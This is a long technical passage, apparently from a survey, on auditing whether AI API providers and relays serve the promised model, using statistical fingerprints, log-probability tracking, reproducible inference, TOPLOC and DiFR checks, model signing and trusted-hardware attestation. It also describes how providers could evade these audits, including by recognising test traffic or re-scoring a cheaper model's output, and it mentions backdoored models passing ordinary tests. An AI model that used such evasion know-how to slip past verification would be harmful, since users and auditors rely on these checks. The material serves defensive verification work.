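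Miao and colleagues turned the same idea into a formal test for relays. It uses only five multiple-choice prompts, which ask the model to pick, for example, a letter, number or colour. The auditor sends each prompt 1,000 times to a trusted endpoint and stores the results. For each audit, the auditor then sends each prompt 50 times to the relay, 250 requests in all. For every prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often each option came up at the two endpoints and gives a p-value.

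Some prompts hardly distinguish a given pair of models, so a plain average of the five p-values could hide strong evidence from one prompt. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, their average is 0.4, which would not indicate a substitution. Miao and colleagues instead use the Cauchy combination test, which converts each p-value p into tan[π(0.5 − p)] before averaging. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.0001 becomes about 3,183. The five converted values average about 637, which converts back into a combined p-value of 0.0005.

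The researchers tested 16 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with each model standing in for every other. For each of the four promised models they studied in more detail, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored reference between $0.06 and $0.96. The 99.5% is a weak measure of false alarms because it averages over 15 substitutes and one honest service. It could be that high even if the test flagged the honest service in 8% of audits. It also doesn't measure how well the test detects a quantized copy of the promised model, because all 16 models were different.

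A later version of the paper by Cai and colleagues calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". That seems fair for quantized copies and for services that use a substitute model for a small share of their answers. It is too harsh for complete swaps, which a relay's customers can now detect for less than five cents, as long as the relay treats the test like other traffic.

This test can also mistake a relay's change to the settings or instructions for a change of model. Miao and colleagues made 26 such changes while keeping the right model. With small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, the test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. When they added an instruction about the style or format of answers, such as to write in lowercase, it flagged DeepSeek's model in at least 99% of audits. In these cases the relay has broken a promise about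 settings or instructions, but a customer who accused it of swapping the model would be wrong.

The stored fingerprints can also help estimate what share of answers comes from a substitute. If the promised model returns "7" 60% of the time, the substitute returns it 20% of the time and the relay returns it 52% of the time, then about one answer in five comes from the substitute. In simulations where half the answers came from each model, the typical error of such estimates was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and less than 2 points with 500. The method assumes that the relay substitutes the same share of every kind of request.

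### The choice of questions

A test can only find differences that its questions bring out. *Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines how many questions an auditor needs to detect further-trained, compressed, backdoored and adaptive variants of a trusted model. The choice of questions mattered more than the kind of modification. One variant that switched its behaviour passed a test made up of repeated tokens but failed a single challenge with mixed questions. A backdoored variant passed every ordinary set of questions. One question was enough to detect it when the auditor used probes designed for the trigger, but designing them requires some knowledge of the trigger.

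The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the number of questions needed may differ for current models. But the altered copy at Prime Intellect fits the general finding, since harmful requests would have exposed it and science questions would not. An auditor should therefore test the promised behavior that matters most to the customer, such as refusals or correct tool calls.

Text-based tests do not cover every service or model. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that when a model calls a tool, several services discard the text and return only the structured action, so a text-based test has nothing to compare. It proposes testing how the model uses tools instead. Models that always reason at length before answering are a problem for single-token fingerprints, because the answer depends on the hidden reasoning. Bruckner excluded such models from his study.

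### Tests on log probabilities

Some services return log probabilities along with the text, and these contain far more information than a single sampled token. In the earlier example, the reply "Hello" shows only that "Hello" is possible, whereas a log probability of −0.317 shows that the model would choose it 73% of the time. An auditor would need hundreds of replies to estimate that percentage from text alone as precisely.

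The same model does not return exactly the same log probabilities each time, because the hardware and the other requests on the server slightly affect the calculation. A strict comparison would constantly flag honest providers. To reduce this noise, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) send the single-letter prompt "x" ten times, request one token each time, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average the values for each token and compare the averages with those from another endpoint or an earlier date. They then use a permutation test to check whether the difference is larger than the noise would explain.

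To test how sensitively three methods detect changes to a model, researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by training them further, removing weights or adding random noise. They compared the methods by the probability that a changed model gets a higher discrepancy score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The methods' costs are calculated for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

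| Method | Probability of ranking the changed model higher | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test on text | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect even a single step of ordinary further training. It was less able to detect LoRA, a popular form of further training that needs fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less.

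Cai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that noise in real services defeats methods based on log probabilities. The two results are compatible because the two groups were solving different problems. Chauvin and colleagues mainly want to know whether an endpoint has changed since the previous day, and much of the noise is the same on both days. In their laboratory tests, both versions of a model also ran on the same kind of hardware. Someone who compares a provider's model with a local copy faces lasting differences in chips and software that averaging cannot remove. The test would register those differences as a change, and its result would not show whether the weights had been altered.

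The same difficulty affects their results from live services. They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The monitoring shows that something changed at these endpoints, which is useful to anyone whose product depends on consistent answers, but it does not show whether anyone served the wrong weights.

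Log probabilities are also often unavailable. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests there more expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a version for services that return only text, where the auditor again looks at just the first token of each answer.

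### Could a provider recognise the test?

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that a provider may use the promised model only for requests it recognises as tests. The same objection casts doubt on market audits. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out this behaviour.

The best reply is to make tests look like ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues use real users' questions and never repeat one. Bruckner argues that people can ask for a random colour or city in endless ways, and that auditors can mix such questions with their normal requests. To imitate the promised model's answers to all of them, a provider would more or less have to run that model. Gao and colleagues have published software that lets customers run the MMD test on their own tasks, so the test requests can resemble their everyday work.

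A provider that cannot tell tests from other requests has to substitute the same share of both, and the auditor can detect that with enough answers. It is unclear how well current tests avoid being recognised. Zhu and colleagues have not tried their test against a provider that knows how it works. Bruckner has not tested whether a model's fingerprint stays the same when the auditor rewords the questions. If it changes, the auditor needs a new reference for each wording. The relay test always uses the same five prompts, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that relays that recognise audit requests remain a problem for future work.

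Ordinary-looking tests run by many customers are therefore more likely to catch a provider that swaps models to save money than someone who alters only one customer's answers. The provider has to swap models for a large share of its traffic, so each customer who runs a different test adds to the risk of discovery. Audits by other customers can't detect changes made only to one customer's answers.

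### A comparison needs a reference

All of these tests compare a service with a reference, so the result is only as good as that reference. An auditor who runs open weights locally must also match the precision, chat template and settings that the provider promised. The exact hardware seems to matter less for tests on text. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on a different type of graphics card, their test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials, not far above the intended 5%. Even a perfect match shows only that the answers fit the reference's distribution. *DiFR* (2025) notes that neither the MMD test nor the rank-based test checks an individual answer against the random seed that produced it.

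For closed models such as GPT-6 Sol, auditors have to rely on the developer's own service. Miao and colleagues did this for 14 of their 16 models and ran the other two themselves. The rank-based test needs a local copy, so it can't be used on closed models. Using the official service works well against dishonest relays, but many customers of shadow APIs have no access to it. They could use someone else's published fingerprint, but they would have to trust the publisher and hope that the developer has not updated the model since. Bruckner warns that fingerprints drift with updates and need regular renewal.

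It is also not always clear which service should count as the reference. Both OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure offer OpenAI's GPT-4, and Bruckner measured a distance of 0.392 between the two services, not much less than the typical distance between different models. An auditor who used one as the reference might accuse the other of substitution. A reference can also contain faulty answers. Anyone who collected one from Anthropic during the routing fault of August 2025 would have included some faulty answers in the standard for judging other providers.

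If the developer is the only provider, users can only compare the service with its own past, as Gao and colleagues and Chauvin and colleagues both suggest. This comparison can reveal that a supposedly fixed model has changed. It cannot show that the original model was the promised one, so a developer that has served the wrong model from the beginning will pass every such test as long as it keeps serving that model.

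## If the weights are public, can someone re-run the computation?

Yes. Anyone with a suitable machine can run open weights, so an auditor can repeat a provider's computation and compare the results. Two machines can produce different text from the same weights even when both run them correctly, so the auditor has to remove those differences or allow for them.

### Running the model yourself

A user who downloads the weights, checks them and runs them at home no longer has to trust a relay or a provider. Until recently, checking the weights was the weak point. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that public model hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model was the one its developer meant to release. They announced a tool for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

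The tool hashes every file that belongs to the model and signs a list of the hashes. The list can cover the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). This matters because a changed chat template can alter the answers even if every weight is correct. The user's copy of the tool recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

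The user also has to check who signed. Anybody can produce a valid signature with their own key, so the user must specify the expected signer when running the tool. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, a model hub, and its *Granite trust, safety and security* gives the email address that should appear as the signer. NVIDIA uses the same format for models in its own catalogue. The practice is still new, and IBM's *Signature verification* describes signature checking as an experimental feature that may change. Without a signature, a user can still compare the file's hash with a published one, but an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash next to it.

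A small model runs on a gaming computer. For *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) ran models with 8 to 10 billion weights on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes.

The largest open models need data-centre equipment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang. Even at 4 bits each, the weights would take up 800 gigabytes, which would require 34 of those gaming cards. NVIDIA tested the model on a server with eight of its B300 chips and cites results from a rack with 72 chips. A company can rent such a machine, but hardly anyone with an everyday question will do so.

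People whose computers have less memory often download a quantized copy instead, which someone other than the developer may have made. Quantizing rounds the weights, which changes the hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The user then has to trust whoever did the rounding, or download the original and round it themselves.

A matching hash and a valid signature show that the file on the user's disk is the one the developer signed. The developer may still have safety-tested a different file, and the signed file may contain a backdoor. Sharif points out in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that signing covers stored model files but not the outputs of a running model.

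Providers can also use signatures. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking them each time a model is used, including when someone selects it for deployment. This would catch a file that someone had swapped in storage. It might not have stopped the intruder at Prime Intellect, who replaced a whole deployment and could have left the check out of the new one. Customers would also have to trust the provider's claim that it had checked.

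### Why the same weights give different text

Suppose the provider behind the tax app has loaded the right file, and an auditor sends the same question to another copy of it. The answers might differ because of random sampling, but they can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up long lists of numbers repeatedly. In an extreme example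 from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals.

A busy server processes many requests together in a batch. The order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size, because its software divides the additions among the chip's cores in whichever way is fastest for that size. In a small batch, several cores may each work out a subtotal of one long sum, while in a large batch a single core may do the whole sum from beginning to end. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the batch size could change a request's results, but the content of the other requests never did.

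Differences between chips have a similar effect. The A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020, adds eight products at a time in one common number format, and software cannot change this grouping. Other generations use different groupings. Cankaya got identical results from two A100s at different cloud companies, but not from different types of chip.

These errors are tiny and usually leave the most probable token unchanged. But when two tokens are almost tied, an error can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects all the text after it. Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. The lab got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York"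 and eight with "New York City".

Rounding can also change the substance of an answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server running SGLang, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. The problem is worst in models that reason at length, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows. An auditor who accused a provider of substitution because two texts differed would therefore often be wrong.

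### Making the calculation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the programs that do the additions on the chip, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a server that normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 after one of them was improved. The lab had not put much effort into making them fast.

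Others have since worked on making the approach faster. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang had adopted it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for that version. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels with the same property and "minimal performance overhead".

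The repeatable modes built into common serving programs can still be very slow on large models. On servers with four chips, Xin and colleagues found that those in SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. It keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes in advance the choices that the software would otherwise base on the batch. If Detent's figures hold up in commercial use, the slowdown will no longer be a good reason for a provider to refuse to offer repeatable computation.

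One of the newer designs lets a provider offer repeatable answers only to customers who request them. A provider might prefer this because it would be cheaper, but the provider would then know which answers someone could check exactly.

Cankaya instead leaves the kernels unchanged. The provider records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips, and the size of each batch. Most of these rarely change, and the batch size adds one number per step. With this record, an auditor can repeat the calculation in the original order and expect every bit to match. A few kernels for quantized models are an exception, because they add numbers in whatever order the cores finish.

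The auditor may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor. In one test, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. But it imitates only NVIDIA chips, and he tested it on a model with 4 billion weights. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of the largest models.

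The big advantage of exact matching over any looser comparison is that the provider can't explain away a mismatch. But it requires a lot of cooperation. A customer who wants to compare ten hosts with different chips and software would need detailed records from all of them.

### Checking an answer without generating it again

The alternative is to accept small differences and look for large ones. This works because rounding errors in the computation affect the output much less than changes to the weights do. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, compared the raw scores that small Llama and Qwen models gave to every possible next token. Changing the batch size moved the scores by at most 10.9 in total. Further training on a single example moved them by at least 471, and rounding the weights to 8 bits moved them by at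 least 3,499.

To make such a comparison, the auditor gives the trusted copy the prompt and the provider's finished answer, and the copy calculates what it would have predicted at each position. A near-tie then affects only one position, whereas a newly generated answer might diverge from the provider's after a few words. This method is also faster than generating a new answer, because the model can process all the positions at once when the text already exists. *DiFR* puts the speedup at three to five times in practice.

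### TOPLOC

Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect developed TOPLOC with a researcher from Together. It compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates on the way to its next token. Activations contain much more information than the text but take up a lot of space. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final layer alone produces 4,096 numbers per token, or 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens.

TOPLOC reduces this to 258 bytes. Once every 32 tokens, the provider's software picks out the 128 largest activations, because rounding affects large values least. It treats each activation's position and size as a point, finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, and stores only the coefficients, which take up less space than the points. With two points, the polynomial would be a straight line. The points (1, 5) and (3, 9) lie on the line y = 2x + 3, so the software could store just 2 and 3. Each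 of the 128 coefficients takes up two bytes, and two more bytes record a setting that the auditor needs to read them. A 600-token answer comes with about 5 kilobytes of this data.

The auditor runs the trusted copy on the text, recalculates the activations and compares them with the stored ones. The check allows up to 38 of the 128 to differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. Where the exponents agree, the remaining digits must be close.

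Ong and colleagues tried this with different chips, different numbers of chips and different software. Honest answers never had more than 28 mismatches, while answers written by another model had at least 125. The researchers also tested three hidden instructions added to prompts, and one of these, to praise tacos, produced at least 67 mismatches. TOPLOC made no mistakes in any of these tests. For a model with 13 billion weights, it added 0.26 milliseconds per token to the provider's work, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

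TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting subtler changes. Ong and colleagues concede that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations is small, and that slight further training or minor changes to the prompt are much harder to detect. *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect quantization. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports detection rates of 82.59% for TOPLOC and 96.02% for its own proposed method on a set of attacks it chose. Both papers promote competing methods, so their researchers had an incentive to find TOPLOC's weak points, whereas TOPLOC's developers had no such incentive when they chose the tests it passed perfectly.

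Matching activations show that the promised model processed the text, but not that it generated the text, and better thresholds cannot fix this. A provider could pass the check by generating an answer with a cheaper model and then running the promised model over it. The provider would still have to run the promised model on every answer, but processing an existing answer costs less than generating one.

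### DiFR

*DiFR* closes this gap by checking which tokens the provider chose. Sampling software gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the customer chooses the seed, anyone with the right weights can predict almost all of the provider's "random" choices.

Most serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the scores are ℓ, the random numbers g and the temperature T, this is the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. The auditor does the same calculation and measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total.

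In the earlier example, "Hello" had a log probability of −0.317 and "Hi" had one of −1.319, which can serve as their scores. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives 0.2 for "Hello" and 0.9 for "Hi". The totals are −0.117 and −0.419, so the model should output "Hello". If the provider returned "Hi", the shortfall would be 0.302, which is suspicious. If the seed had instead given 1.2 for "Hi", its total would have been −0.119 and the shortfall only 0.002. Rounding could easily cause a difference that small, so the auditor should not treat it as suspicious.

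In experiments with three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of the tokens from honest setups matched exactly. The auditor averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with what honest setups produce. The experiments also tested Activation-DiFR, a variant that compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, but needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. The table shows roughly how many tokens each method needed for near-perfect detection, with false alarms limited to 1%.

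| What the provider changed | Comparing tokens | Comparing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 300 | 2 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens rounded to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand | Cannot detect it |

Comparing tokens also revealed 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, whereas the black-box tests on text mostly missed them. The comparison was less reliable when the honest setups varied. With the largest of the three models and a mixture of chips, it could no longer detect the change in temperature. One honest program differed from the others about as much as a server that rounded its stored results to 8 bits. No threshold can settle whether a difference of that size is acceptable or a broken promise, so the auditor has to decide.

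The token comparison requires no extra computation from the provider. The auditor runs a single pass through the trusted copy, whereas the rank-based test requires 100 answers per prompt. But the provider has to accept seeds from customers and disclose how its software samples, which is easy with vLLM because its code is public. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a small one draft text for it to check. Speculative decoding would need its own version of the test.

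Customers of open models can already run a limited version of this check without the provider's help. At temperature 0 there are no random numbers, so the customer only has to check that the provider returned the most probable token each time. This would expose an honest mistake, such as a wrong chat template, but a dishonest provider could evade the check by running the promised model for requests at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for everything else.

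### How many answers to check

Nobody has to check every answer. If a provider substitutes a share p of its answers and an auditor checks k of them at random, the probability of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the provider substitutes a share p of its answers, k checks all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With 1% substituted, 300 checks catch at least one substituted answer with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In general, the auditor needs about 3/p checks to reach 95%, which is 30 if the provider substitutes one answer in ten and 3,000 if it substitutes one in a thousand. This number hardly depends on whether the provider gives a hundred thousand answers or a billion.

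The checks would cost little. Cankaya cites OpenRouter averages of about 5,400 tokens per prompt and 600 per answer, so 300 checks would cover 1.8 million tokens. At three dollars per million, within the range *DiFR* mentions, they would cost about $5.40. The auditor would also need a trusted machine that can hold the model.

The formula assumes that the provider cannot tell which answers the auditor will check. Re-running meets this assumption better than the tests in the previous section, which send special questions that a provider might recognise. With a shared seed or stored activations, the auditor can choose which answers to check at random, after the provider has sent them. Prime Intellect relied on this when it trained a model using strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how the computers' owners earned rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, without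 knowing which work the company would check.

Checks must also be reliable. If each one detects a substituted answer only 80% of the time, the probability of catching the provider falls from 95% to 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of honest answers fail the check, an honest provider will fail at least one of 300 checks about 95% of the time. An auditor who wants to treat a single failure as proof needs a far lower false-alarm rate. At one in 100,000, an honest provider would fail at least one of 300 checks only 0.3% of the time.

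This limits which substitutions the formula applies to. *DiFR* can usually detect 4-bit weights from a 600-token answer. A subtler change may take thousands of tokens to detect, so the auditor has to pool several answers. If only 1% of them come from the altered copy, the rest will hide the difference. Comparing activations or matching every bit avoids this problem because a few tokens are enough.

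Like the tests on text, random checks work better against a provider that cheats to save money than against an intruder who alters very few answers. If one answer in a million is altered, the auditor would need about three million checks to catch one. But a customer worried about a particular answer can have that answer checked, which isn't possible with statistical tests of the whole service. Customers without the hardware to run the check themselves would have to show the auditor their prompt.

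### When the weights are secret

All these methods require a copy of the weights. For closed models, that leaves the developer and anyone to whom the developer gives access.

Developers have good reasons to check their own services. One of the faults that affected Anthropic's models in 2025 kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and according to *DiFR* it went unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic could probably have found it much sooner by re-running a sample of its answers on a reference copy and comparing the results. In one of the paper's experiments, the software picked a token at random from a short list of candidates 1% of the time, and this kind of comparison detected the change after a modest number of tokens for the smaller of the two models tested. A developer could check cloud companies that host its models in the same way.

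None of this helps a user who doubts the developer. An outside auditor could help, and Cankaya considers an even more demanding case, in which rival countries check each other's computing centres under a treaty. The auditor would need the weights or supervised access to a machine that holds them, and developers guard their weights closely. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic spot checks that do not reveal the weights.

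Users would then have to trust that the auditor is competent and independent, and that the developer gave it the promised weights rather than cheaper ones served in their place. If the developer had published a commitment to the weights when it released the model, the auditor could check them against it. The auditor also needs a fair sample of real answers. A developer that selects the sample can leave out answers from a substituted model, so it would be safer for users to send the auditor their own prompts, answers and seeds.

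## Can trusted hardware report which model is running?

Trusted hardware can report which model is running if the user trusts the chip and whoever physically controls it. Some processors can sign a report of which software they have loaded, and that software can add a hash of the model's weights. Users can check the report without the weights or a powerful machine, so this method also works for closed models if the developer has published a hash or commitment. But since September 2025, researchers have forged such reports several times, once with a device that costs $159 to build.

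### Memory that the provider cannot read

Normally, whoever runs a server can read and change everything in its memory, including the program that serves the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor designed to prevent this. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) lists its three main properties: isolation from all other software on the machine, protected memory, and remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check which program the TEE is running.

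The two main TEEs for cloud servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the provider's software never receives. The provider can still switch the virtual machine off or cut its network connection. SGX, another Intel technology, protects a single program instead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found TDX much easier to work with than SGX, but TDX users have to trust everything inside the virtual machine, including the operating system.

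Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the GPU starts in a protected state, encrypts its traffic with the processor and produces its own attestation report, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The first generation to offer this mode, which includes the H100, does not encrypt the GPU's memory. It also leaves the direct links between GPUs unprotected, so GPUs have to share data by a slower route through the processor. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both the memory and the links. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would depend on those links because its 552 gigabytes of weights would need at least four Blackwell B200 chips.

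### From the factory to the signed report

Attestation relies on secret key material that the chip maker builds into each processor and that nobody should be able to extract. The maker also signs a certificate identifying the matching public key as that of a genuine chip.

When the provider starts the virtual machine, the chip hashes the machine's software. This hash is called the measurement. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor computes the measurement and later signs the reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

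A user who wants to check the machine sends it a nonce, a random number chosen for this one request. The TEE signs the measurement and the nonce together. In the notation of Duddu and He, the attestation σ is

σ = Sign(secret key, Hash(code), nonce)

The user's software checks σ with the public key. A provider cannot reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong nonce.

Real reports contain more than this, and Intel's guide to TDX suggests several checks. The user's software can follow the chain of certificates from the signature back to Intel, confirm that the chip's security software is recent enough, and compare the measurement with the expected one. It can also check a short field that the virtual machine itself fills in. If the model runs on a GPU, the software also checks NVIDIA's report.

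A valid report does not show that the machine it describes will answer the prompt. The server program therefore creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the report field it controls. The user's software encrypts the connection with that key, so only the attested machine should be able to read the prompt. A relay can pass on the encrypted messages, but it can't read them or add a line to the system prompt. If the app's server makes the connection, users still have to trust the app.

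Securely binding the connection to the machine is hard. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, who examined seven ways of doing this. With all seven, an attacker could make a user's software verify a genuine server but encrypt its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected real systems, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. An attacker could use it to present a report for the promised model and answer with another.

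### Adding the weights to the report

The measurement identifies the server software but not normally the weights, which are usually in separate files. The server program therefore has to load the weights into protected memory, hash them and include the hash in its field of the report. The user can rely on this hash because the measurement shows which program calculated it. The next section covers how the user knows what that program does.

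Suppose the tax app uses the toy model from earlier, with weights 12, 7, 30 and 5 and published hash 36. The app picks the nonce 4071 and sends it to the provider. The server program replies with its public key, the weight hash 36 and a signed report that covers the key, the hash and the nonce. The app follows the certificates back to the chip makers, then compares the measurement with the one published for this server program. Everything matches, so the app encrypts the question about the bicycle and sends it.

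Now suppose the provider swaps the file for one in which the 7 is an 8. When the server program next starts, the hash it calculates is 38. Because this is not 36, the app never sends the question. The provider could try to get around the check in other ways.

| What the provider tries | Why it should fail |
|---|---|
| It edits the server program so that it always returns 36 | The program's measurement changes |
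| It sends last week's report, from before the swap | The report contains an old nonce |
| It attests one machine and answers from another | The second machine lacks the secret key and cannot read the question |
| It runs the model on an unprotected GPU | That GPU has no valid report of its own |
| It replaces the file on disk after the program has loaded it | The program keeps using the copy in protected memory |

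The last row depends on the program hashing the same copy of the file that it uses. If the program hashed the file on disk and then read it again to load it, the provider could swap the file in between.

Hashing the weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at two gigabytes per second would take between four and five minutes, but the program only has to do this once each time it starts.

This kind of check would probably have exposed the intruder at Prime Intellect. The abliterated weights have a different hash from DeepSeek's, so a customer's software would have refused to connect to the replacement, but only if it checked the report.

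For a closed model, users compare the reported hash with the developer's commitment and learn nothing else about the weights. If the developer hasn't published a commitment, users can still record the hash and check whether it changes. Like the statistical tests that compare a service with its own past, this can't show that the first version was the promised one, but it detects any change to the weights, even one too small to affect the answers.

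### How much slower is it?

Two studies measured the cost by running the same model with and without protection.

| Model | Chip | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | One Intel Xeon processor, TDX or SGX | Various batch and prompt sizes | Under 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | One H100 | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4–8% |
| Qwen3-8B | One B200, standard SGLang | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
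| Qwen2.5-72B | One B200, patched SGLang | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Four B200s, patched SGLang | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14% |

The first two rows come from Chrapek and colleagues and the rest from Asad and Grunseid. On a single Intel processor, protection also increased the delay before each token by up to 20%. When a model had to run across two processors, the overhead rose to between 12% and 24% with TDX and as much as 230% with SGX.

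On the B200, protection mainly slows the transfer of data and commands between chips, and hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Each command the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In a test with the serving program vLLM and a model with 9 billion weights, each step of generating text required about 185 such commands. This added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, so the server lost a third of its speed. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay.

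The loss of 34% to 39% with standard SGLang has a related cause. The GPU usually starts on the next token while the previous one is still being sent back to the processor, but in confidential mode it has to wait for that transfer to finish. Asad and Grunseid nearly eliminated the loss on a single GPU with patches that move the transfer to a separate worker. In June 2026, the patches were not yet standard in the main serving programs, so a provider that switched on confidential mode without them could easily conclude that it was too slow.

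When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes a slowdown that software can't remove. Most of the delay occurs while the model reads the prompt, so it takes up a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. With eight GPUs, the slowdown was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and between 1% and 4% for answers of 2,048.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, although they cite a similar result from NVIDIA and also publish the unflattering results for standard software. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, or test whether the protection is secure.

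### Checking an unprotected GPU from inside a TEE

Many GPUs have no confidential mode. A provider using them could still run a small trusted part of the work on a processor with a TEE and use that part to check the GPU's results.

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and it is much easier to check such a product than to calculate it. The usual method is Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the GPU has to multiply the matrices A and B and returns C. The TEE picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

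A(Br) = Cr

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose the GPU returns this as C. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (2, 4), and A(Br) and Cr are both (10, 22), so the result passes. If the GPU had returned 7 in place of 6, Cr would have been (11, 22), and the TEE would have caught the error. With r = (1, 0), the TEE would have missed the error, because that r ignores the second column of C. If each check uses a new r made of random zeros and ones, it catches a wrong result at least half the time, so 20 checks would all miss it less than once in a million.

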